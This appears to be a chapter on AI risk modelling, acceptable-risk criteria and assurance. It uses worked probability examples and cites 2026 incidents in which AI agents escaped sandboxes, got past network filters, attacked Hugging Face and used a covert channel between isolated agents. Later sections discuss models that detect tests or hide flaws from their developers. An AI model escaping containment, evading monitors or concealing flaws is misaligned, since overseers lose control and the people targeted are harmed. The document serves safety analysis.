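The calculation about learning from incidents uses an invented figure, a 2% chance that each incident causes irreversible loss of control. A developer deciding whether to run a model needs figures it can defend, and risk modelling is the usual way to get them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes risk modelling as two linked tasks, building scenarios that trace how a source of danger could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how severe each scenario is.

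AI developers have mostly measured capabilities rather than the likelihood and severity of harm. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could contribute to harm, but the harm also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and how well the target defends itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat test scores as an input to a risk model.

### One scenario, five methods

Suppose the company with the research model wants to know how likely one of its agents is to break into another organization's computers. The figures here are invented.

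A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. For an agent to reach the internet unnoticed, it needs a way out, and the monitoring system has to miss the escape. The way out could be a flaw in the sandbox, a mistake in the network settings, or an employee who grants access by accident. If these have a 2%, 3% and 1% chance of letting an agent out in a given year, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

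1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 5.9%.

If the monitoring system misses one escape in ten, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.59% a year. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event, which engineers call minimal cut sets. This tree has three, and each includes a missed escape, so better monitoring helps whichever way the agent gets out.

An event tree works forwards from an event to its possible outcomes. Suppose an escaped agent has a 20% chance of attacking somebody, the company's staff have a 50% chance of failing to stop the attack in time, and the target's own defences have a 30% chance of failing. An escape then leads to a break-in with a probability of 3%. Combining the two trees gives

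0.0059 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00018, or about 1 in 5,700 a year.

If a break-in costs $50 million, the average loss is about $8,800 a year.

A bow-tie diagram combines both trees, with the escape in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. It also marks the safeguards along each path, so the company can see whether it has safeguards to prevent an escape but none to limit the damage.

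In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts ask how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. They might find, for example, that the monitoring system stops recording when its disk is full. In an extended version, they score each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores. The product is only a rough guide, because a catastrophic but rare failure that scores 10 × 1 × 5 gets the same 50 points as a minor one that scores 2 × 5 × 5.

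All four methods are used mainly to find things that fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is also used to find accidents in which every part works as intended. Analysts describe the company as a set of controllers, such as reviewers and approval software, that give instructions and receive feedback. They then work out when an instruction would be unsafe. Suppose the approval software grants a request if no reviewer objects within 30 minutes, so that work can continue overnight, and the alert system holds back routine messages during an emergency, so that staff can concentrate. If an agent asks for internet access during an emergency, no reviewer sees the request and the software grants it. Chin recommends STPA for harms that arise from feedback and interaction, and traditional methods for those in which one event leads directly to the next.

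### Where the probabilities come from

Hardly anyone has data on escaped agents, so the company would have to ask experts for most of its figures. In the Delphi method, a structured form of expert elicitation, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of dominant personalities, but it does not remove biases the experts share, such as the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events they can easily recall. A panel that met the week after the attack on Hugging Face would probably have given higher figures than the same panel a month earlier, and it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from bias and how much from learning.

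Experts are also uncertain about their own answers. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the experts' best guess is that each works 10% of the time, but they think the true figure for each is either 2% or 50%, with equal probability. Multiplying the best guesses gives a 0.1% chance that the attack succeeds. A Monte Carlo simulation picks 2% or 50% at random for each step, multiplies the three numbers, and repeats this thousands of times. The results range from 0.0008% to 12.5%, with an average of about 1.8%. This is about 18 times the estimate from the best guesses, because the few combinations with high values account for most of the average.

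The simulation treats the three steps as unrelated, but one cause may affect several of them. A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is very good at attacking software. If it is, it has a 50% chance of escaping the sandbox and a 50% chance of evading the monitoring system. If not, it has a 1% chance of each. Overall, each event has a probability of 10.8%, so somebody who assumed independence would put the chance of both at about 1.2%. The network gives

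0.2 × 0.5² + 0.8 × 0.01² ≈ 5.0%.

It also shows how to use new evidence. If the model escapes, the probability that it is very good at attacks rises from 20% to 93%, and the probability that it will evade the monitoring system rises from 10.8% to 46%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes two limits of Bayesian networks. First, a standard network cannot contain feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Second, the number of probabilities to estimate for an event doubles with each added yes-or-no cause, so an event with ten such causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

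### Bands instead of precise figures

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) aims to be as systematic as nuclear risk assessment without claiming the same precision. Assessors work through the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than relying on a list of well-known attacks. They then trace paths forward from causes to harms, as event trees do, and backward from harms to causes, as fault trees do. They look for harms from competence, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and from incompetence, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

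The method described by Touzet and colleagues places each harm in one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood in one of several broad bands. Assessors estimate the likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. If these are 50%, 10% and 20%, the result is 1%. For a model that might act on its own, the second probability would have to be the probability that it does so.

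Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they make it harder to add risks together. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur that year.

### What five other industries do

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all of them combine likelihood estimates with fixed tests or requirements that do not depend on likelihood.

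| Industry | Estimates of likelihood | Fixed tests or requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Frequencies for thousands of possible accident sequences | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents, under pessimistic assumptions |
| Aviation | A matrix of likelihood and severity | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off |
| Cyber security | Simulations of the average annual loss in money | Severity scores for known software flaws |
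| Finance | Estimates of how much a bank could lose, and how often | Stress tests, such as a severe recession |
| US Navy submarines | Only for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding |

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both as well, because some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. Nuclear engineers can list severe accidents because reactors follow known physics, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose model, and the model may find a way around whatever boundary its developers choose. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

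Developers can already apply some fixed requirements to a model's surroundings, such as the hardware limit on outgoing data.

### A quantitative study of AI and cyber crime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify one kind of AI risk. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states, using RAND's five categories of attacker. For each kind of attack, it estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

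Modest changes in these factors can have a large combined effect. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 120 gangs, 25 attempts, 8% and $1.1 million, the damage becomes $264 million, although no factor has doubled.

To connect the factors with AI capabilities, the study used two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of practice hacking challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Experts estimated, for example, how often attackers would succeed at a given step if their AI system could solve a given task. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to provide about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated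 five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage compared with a world in which attackers got no real help from AI. The estimates rose further for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four factors was consistently the most important, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

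The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. It also fell because Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI estimates. Such ranges can leave out rare large losses, which can dominate an average. For example, a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $101 million give an average loss of $11 million, but ignoring the larger loss reduces the average to $1 million. The apparent benefit of AI in these scenarios may therefore reflect how Claude chose its ranges more than how AI would affect attackers.

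For the one scenario that both Claude and human experts assessed, Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the experts' estimate of the overall increase in damage could be more than ten times Claude's. The experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

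The study is also partly circular because Claude's score on Cybench helped define the capabilities of current AI, and Claude then estimated what those capabilities would mean. Jackson and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable as AI systems get better at recognizing when people are evaluating them.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models leave out how defenders would respond, cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack, and probably handle extreme losses badly, because such losses are hard for people to estimate. The study also assumes that a human attacker has unrestricted access to the AI system, so its estimates do not directly apply to the company's question of what its model might do by itself.

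### How much a clean record proves

A developer could avoid asking experts by running its model many times and counting failures. Suppose it observes none in n independent trials. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record has not made implausible, statisticians usually set this probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

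This is known as the rule of three, and it gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. The same calculation gave the earlier limit of 0.3% for an oracle with no errors in 1,000 answers. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to support different claims. The cost is based on $168 a trial, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost at $168 each |
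|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,400 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | $504 million |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 4.7 million trials. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a developer that runs a million agents a day would have about one failure a day.

The developer also has to account for failures that its checks miss. If they miss half of all failures, it needs six million trials with no detected failures instead of three million. The trials must also be representative of real use. Suppose a model is dangerous only when it finds a working password, which happens once in 10,000 real runs. Three million realistic trials would include about 300 such cases, but three million trials in an environment without passwords would include none, so they would not test how the model behaves when it finds one.

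### Two counts that differ almost 4,000-fold

Failure rates are easy to misread, as two published counts from 2026 show. Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about 1 in 47,000. Cross reports unauthorized actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, which is almost 4,000 times the first rate.

Chance cannot explain the difference between ten cases in 122 and three in 141,006. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 4% to 15% for the first and about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 for the second. Even the low end of the first range is more than 600 times the high end of the second.

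Some of the gap arises because AISI counted runs while Anthropic counted incidents. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, so comparing runs with runs reduces the difference to about 1,900-fold. The six runs are also not independent events, since most affected one organization.

The initial count of three incidents was also too low. Anthropic says its first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports how many transcripts Anthropic scanned in total. Dividing four by 481 million gives a rate of about 1 in 120 million, though the models' behaviour is the same whichever total is used. A run is evidence of restraint only if the model had an opportunity to misbehave, and nobody has published how many of the 481 million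 runs offered one.

Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Anthropic was searching old records for break-ins, whereas AISI's count could include much less serious actions. The models, tasks and instructions also differed. Neither rate is wrong, but averaging them or using one to check the other would be a mistake.

Neither rate predicts what a stronger model will do. The rule of three applies only to the model tested, under the conditions of the test. In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-5.5 never attacked an out-of-scope target, and more runs of GPT-5.5 would not have let anyone calculate GPT-6 Astra's much higher rate.

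### Where the methods break down

As Jackson and colleagues point out, nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, because no such catastrophe has occurred and the model is meant to help prevent one. Insurers, by contrast, can check a model of flood damage against flood records. Researchers can still test parts of a catastrophe model. For example, they can measure how much more novice hackers achieve with an AI system than without one, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step in the model. But it is becoming harder to compare against attackers without AI, because more and more attackers use it.

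An adversary chooses targets deliberately, as the example of the clinic's generator showed, and this also changes how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose a network has two weak points, with a 6% and a 5% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent accidents, repairing the first weak point reduces the overall risk from 10.7% to 5%. An attacker who can make only one attempt will choose the first weak point, or the second if the first has been repaired, so the same repair only reduces the risk from 6% to 5%.

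Dependence between causes is hard to model, even for analysts who know about it. A risk model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Jackson and colleagues say most current models assume that these factors are independent, although an AI system's abilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. But adding these connections to a model requires more estimates, and if those estimates are poor, the model may become more uncertain instead of more accurate.

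Some harms also have no obvious maximum. The clinic could not lose more than $40,000 worth of vaccines, but nobody can name a similar limit for an AI system that escapes human control. Suppose losses of $1 million have a 10% chance each year, and every tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. Each level then adds $100,000 to the average annual loss:

$1 million × 1/10 = $10 million × 1/100 = $100 million × 1/1,000 = $100,000.

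The average loss depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. If each loss considered is ten times larger than the one before but only one-fifth as likely, it adds twice as much to the average, and the largest loss accounts for more than half of the total. This is the problem of tail risk, in which rare, extreme outcomes contribute more to the average than all the common ones combined.

Banks use value-at-risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 95% of days. This doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the other 5%, so banks also estimate the average loss on those days from their records of many bad days. AI developers have no such records for the outcomes that matter most. An average is also not very informative if one possible outcome is the end of the organization or the death of everyone it might have compensated.

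These problems amount to what analysts call deep uncertainty, in which experts disagree about how the scenarios are structured as well as how likely they are. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give different results, analysts can find out which assumption is responsible. Similar results are more reassuring, but only if the models do not all leave out the same scenario.

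### Whether to use numbers anyway

The best argument for numerical risk estimates is that they make disagreement specific. Nobody should believe the company's estimate that its chance of causing a break-in is 1 in 5,700 a year, but an engineer who rejects it has to say which part is wrong, and the company can then investigate that part. If the company had written only that the risk was "low", two people could agree and mean different things. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing uncertain estimates.

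Estimates can also help rank options when the total is unreliable. In the company's fault tree, halving the share of escapes that the monitoring system misses would halve the chance of an unnoticed escape, whether the true share is 10% or 40%. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different figures for annual damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. Nuclear power offers some historical support, since its engineers used probabilistic methods much more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Equipment failures and human errors combined in that accident in a way that the older analysis of fixed scenarios had struggled to predict.

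The argument against numerical estimates is that people take a number more seriously than the guesses behind it. A manager who sees an average loss of $8,800 a year might refuse to spend $20,000 on better monitoring. Another analyst, after reading about OpenAI's agents, might estimate that the monitoring system misses 50% of escapes instead of 10%, that an escaped agent attacks 80% of the time instead of 20%, and that staff fail to stop it 90% of the time instead of 50%. The average loss would then be 36 times as high, at about $318,000 a year, and the manager would approve the spending. Neither analyst has data that could show whose estimates are closer to the truth. The US Navy does not certify submarines on the basis of estimated probabilities, because nobody can verify the estimates.

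Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that a complicated risk model could give a false sense of accuracy when its inputs are poor. They also pointed out that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound may be enough to choose between two safeguards or to show that a system is too dangerous to run, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that a system is safe enough.

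## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

An upper bound on risk can guide a decision only once somebody has decided how high it may be. Risk criteria are levels of risk, set in advance, that managers compare with an estimate. The clinic's manager set one when she decided to tolerate an average loss of $2,000 a year in spoiled vaccines. Criteria are harder to set when people might die, especially when those people are not the ones who profit.

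### How Britain limits the risk of death

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has some of the clearest criteria. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three bands, with these guideline figures for one person's chance of death in a year:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, whatever the benefits | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
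| Tolerable, if kept as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

Risks in most industries are far below the upper limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, and 1 service worker in 389,000.

A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political judgement about industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger from the plants, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The word "tolerable" entered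 nuclear policy after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, when Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk because public opinion should underlie the evaluation.

In the middle band, a company must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board, about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. A company may leave out a safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE does not excuse a company because it cannot afford the safeguard, and it warns that even a practice that a whole industry follows may not be good enough.

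For major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of an accident that would kill 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. On average it saves

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 0.0025 lives a year,

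which is worth about £4,100. With a ratio of 10, the company has to install the safeguard unless it costs more than about £41,000 a year.

### What a risk matrix hides

Many organizations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Suppose a company calls a loss likely if its annual probability is above 10% and severe if it exceeds $1 million. It rates a risk as high if the loss is both, and as medium if it is only one. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million is then rated high and a 9% chance of losing $9 million is rated medium, even though the medium risk has an average annual loss of $810,000, nearly seven times the high risk's $121,000.

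The matrix would also give the $1.1 million risk the same rating as a 90% chance of losing $1 billion. Such errors matter most when more likely harms tend to be less severe. A matrix can then rank risks less accurately than random guessing. AI risks often follow this pattern, and the top severity level may have to cover both a serious data breach and a global catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still accepts matrices as one way to express a risk estimate.

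### Whose objectives count

Under ISO 31000, an organization bases its risk criteria on its own objectives. ISO defines "risk appetite" as the amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain, and notes that one party's opportunity may be another's threat. Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), instead defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It counts injury to people and damage to property or the environment as harm, whoever suffers them.

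The choice between the two standards can reverse a decision. Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion from releasing a model, and its customers would gain another $1 billion. The release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, but the developer is worth only $100 billion, so it can't lose more than that. Its own expected result is

$2 billion − 1% × $100 billion = a gain of $1 billion.

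For everyone together, the expected result is

$2 billion + $1 billion − 1% × $500 billion = a loss of $2 billion.

A developer could therefore follow ISO 31000 carefully and still release the model. An organization can adopt public safety as an objective and derive its criteria from the law, but the standard leaves that choice to the organization. Guide 51 instead bases acceptable risk on "the current values of society", which are hard to apply until a public body turns them into figures, as happened with Canvey Island.

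### Whether ISO 31000 can work against a superintelligence

Critics have argued since 2019 that ISO 31000 and methods with the same structure would fail against a superintelligence at nearly every stage. Managers could not identify the risks, because they would imagine only what a human attacker might do. They could not estimate likelihoods, because no superintelligence has ever existed. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by studying each component, but only when they know how the plant could fail. The critics add that risk managers tend to treat risks one at a time, so they miss common causes, and that a superintelligence would work against whatever safeguards they chose.

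In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in much the way the critics had described as predictable, in which an AI system gets into a network, spreads, and takes control of resources. The critics doubted that a superintelligence would act so conventionally. The attack does not refute them, because the agents were not superintelligent, but a plan based on ordinary attacks would have covered the most serious incident so far. The objection about common causes is also weaker than it looks, because ISO 31000 does not prevent anyone from using the nuclear industry's methods to deal with common causes.

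The critics propose instead to borrow from crime prevention and focus on the attacker's intent. A separate system would monitor signs such as power consumption and processor use, and people would intervene at the treacherous turn that Turchin's circuit breakers are meant to catch. This requires guessing which signs a hostile system would give, which has much the same weakness as guessing which attacks it would make. A model that planned a deception during its normal work might not use any extra power.

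The objection about likelihood is the hardest to answer. Without an estimate of how often an adaptive opponent will succeed, nobody can check whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000. ISO 31000 still includes the option of avoiding a risk by not starting the activity, so its methods can justify a decision not to run a superintelligence even if they can't justify running one.

### Capability thresholds instead of risk criteria

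AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. These thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, when there is no record of harm from which to calculate a likelihood.

Test scores leave out much of what determines risk. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in its framework. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were therefore running on models that OpenAI had not classified as Critical. The attack also depended on missing filters, impossible tasks and a connected package service, none of which ability tests measure.

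Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after announcing the classification, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Crossing the threshold meant that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards, but the threshold couldn't be used to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable because it didn't specify how much harm, at what probability, would be too much.

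Ziosi and colleagues found several further problems in how developers decide what risk to accept. Some developers stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others respond by adding stronger safeguards, which makes their decisions hard for outsiders to compare. Developers also often leave out a safety margin, although the EU code calls for one to cover errors in testing, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. AISI forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy range, but two models then solved it, which suggests how large such errors can be.

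Developers also increasingly judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. The baseline might be human performance, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, then after 20 models the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7,

even though every step looked small. European transport regulators use a similar comparison when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, but that rule does not let the risk creep upwards.

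Most developers' frameworks don't explain how to add up different risks, even though many small ones can amount to a large one. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability, so it is unclear how to include them in a total. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block a release.

### What decided the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own work several times in 2026. These decisions are better evidence of its criteria than its published framework is.

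| Decision | What prompted it | Criterion | Was it fixed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing some internal work on Astra, August | Possible Critical ability | Strengthened security controls | No, the controls were new |
| Restricting Astra's cyber tools, September | Tests of ability | The Critical threshold | Yes |
| Pausing tool use by its most capable models, September | Agents' conduct during training | Confidence in additional safeguards | Apparently not |
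| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal safety tests | Reliably staying within its authorized scope | Unclear |

OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks in August. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported the two-week pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the headline indicates that the company was changing its safety rules at the same time.

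Press accounts disagree about the cause of OpenAI's September pause in training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got past a network filter on September 20. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If outsiders cannot tell which event caused the pause, they cannot predict what kind of event would cause another. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

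The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks closer to a proper risk criterion. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is a test of conduct, which bears more directly on harm than a test of ability does. But developers need to define "reliably" with a number, because a model that exceeds its scope in one run in 1,000 might pass one developer's test and fail another's.

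In defence of OpenAI's approach, no rule written in advance could have anticipated everything its agents did, and a company that stops without a rule is safer than one that continues because no rule covers the problem. However, a company that is free to decide when to stop is also free to start again when the delay becomes expensive. To guard against this, the clinic's manager wrote down her limit before estimating the risk.

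Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes how Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore pause development of one model and continue with another that was equally dangerous, depending on how far behind its competitors were.

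A single company has some reason not to pause if its competitors will continue. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 4.9%, and if one developer pauses, it falls only to 3.9%. That developer bears the whole cost of pausing but removes only about a fifth of the risk, and even that reduction may disappear if a less careful rival takes its customers. But if all five reason this way, none of them pauses. A limit that applies to all of them would avoid this problem, which is an argument for having a regulator set it.

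Anthropic has paused some work even without the pledge. In August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Like most of OpenAI's pauses, this one followed incidents.

### Weighing a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose an AI system would save a million lives a year through better medicine, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The main approaches to deciding whether to use it give different answers.

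Expected value compares averages. The system would cause

8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 deaths a year on average,

which is fewer than the million it saves, so on this measure people should run it. The result is fragile, however. If the true probability is 1 in 5,000, the average rises to 1.6 million deaths and the answer reverses. In the last section, two analysts using the same risk model differed by a factor of 36. HSE also objects that weighing costs against benefits, used alone, sets no upper limit on risk and ignores the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable.

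A fixed ceiling rules out anything above a certain probability, whatever the benefits. HSE's limit for one member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the system would sit exactly on the line. But that limit concerns the risk to an individual, and here everyone would die together. The withdrawn chemical-site guidance assumed that if an accident would kill ten times as many people, its highest tolerable frequency should be ten times lower. Extending HSE's limit for 50 deaths to eight billion in this way gives

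1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year.

The system would exceed this limit by a factor of 80 million. HSE meant the criterion for industrial sites, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how strict a limit the principle implies when applied consistently. No amount of testing could demonstrate such a low probability, so the limit would in effect prohibit the system unless its developer had some other kind of proof.

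The precautionary approach is to reject the system without calculating its risk. HSE accepts that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". This approach suits cases where nobody trusts the estimates. But applied strictly, it would forbid almost everything, because someone can describe a remote path to disaster from nearly any activity, including deciding to do without AI.

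Refusing or delaying also has a cost. ISO's vocabulary counts not taking an opportunity as a source of risk, and HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more. In the example, each year of delay costs a million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the overall chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000.

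Anyone who counts future generations as well as people alive today will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in extinction risk, because extinction would prevent future lives too. Someone who expects a less careful developer to go ahead in the meantime may think a delay increases the risk.

HSE combines these approaches by setting a ceiling on risk, weighing costs and benefits below it, and applying good practice throughout. For AI, a ceiling is more defensible than expected value alone, because an expected-value comparison that reverses when an estimate doubles is a poor basis for risking everyone's life. Who sets the ceiling matters at least as much. Developers can supply evidence about the risk, but they gain from a higher ceiling, and the people who would bear the loss have not agreed to one.

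### Limits in law

In US aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues cite its rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. No comparable limit applies to catastrophes caused by AI.

The EU comes closest to setting a limit on acceptable risk. Its code of practice requires criteria for accepting risk, but developers choose the criteria. They must also explain in a report on each model why they released it. In the United States, the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the most advanced models, takes effect on January 1, 2027. In Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive publishes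 numerical risk limits for chemical plants, the government's AI update of September 7 listed no bill on advanced AI.

Rules that apply at release also miss part of the danger, because developers usually run their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how developers decide on internal use, and some researchers suspect that many have no formal process. The company's research model may never reach a customer, so the decision to run it might fall outside any rule about releases.

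## Testing, proof and safety cases

A limit on acceptable risk is useful only if somebody can give good reasons for believing that a system stays below it. Engineers call such reasons assurance. Assurance is separate from safety, since a bridge may be sound even if nobody has inspected it, and inspectors can miss a crack. But without inspections, the city has no good grounds for opening the bridge.

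### What a red team can establish

In a penetration test, an organization asks people to break into its systems and report how they did it. Red teaming is a broader exercise in which testers imitate an adversary, and AI developers also use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave. These exercises can prove that a system has a flaw but not that it has none, because other testers, or the same testers with more time, might find one.

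Testers can sometimes estimate how much they have missed. Suppose two teams independently search the same sandbox. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 flaws, or 60%, so its 15 flaws are probably about 60% of the total, which would be

15 / 0.6 = 25.

Together the teams have found 23 different flaws, so about two remain. If only three flaws had been on both lists, the same method would give an estimated total of 100, with 68 still to find.

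The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the sandbox also has ten flaws that neither team is skilled enough to recognize. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate of undiscovered flaws is still two, but a more capable model might find all 12. A clean report from human testers is therefore good evidence about attackers of similar ability, but weak evidence about a model that is better than the testers.

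A developer can reduce this gap by using its models as testers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company had its strongest models attack its containment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the agents escaped from virtual machines and found a covert channel between agents that OpenAI meant to isolate. OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several virtual machines and now monitors for signs of such cooperation.

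These testers were about as capable as the systems OpenAI wanted to contain, which makes their results more informative than a human team's. However, the next model may be more capable than the testers, and a model trying to escape would have a reason not to report the best flaw it found. A developer can plant known flaws and check whether the model reports them, but this won't show whether it is hiding a flaw that nobody else knows about.

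A model that can recognize a test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, so good behavior in tests becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognizing tests.

Tests also miss situations that their designers did not think of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November paper in which Anthropic said that tests using a single prompt may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists the limits of red teaming among the reasons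 to doubt developers' safety assessments.

### A measurement at its limit

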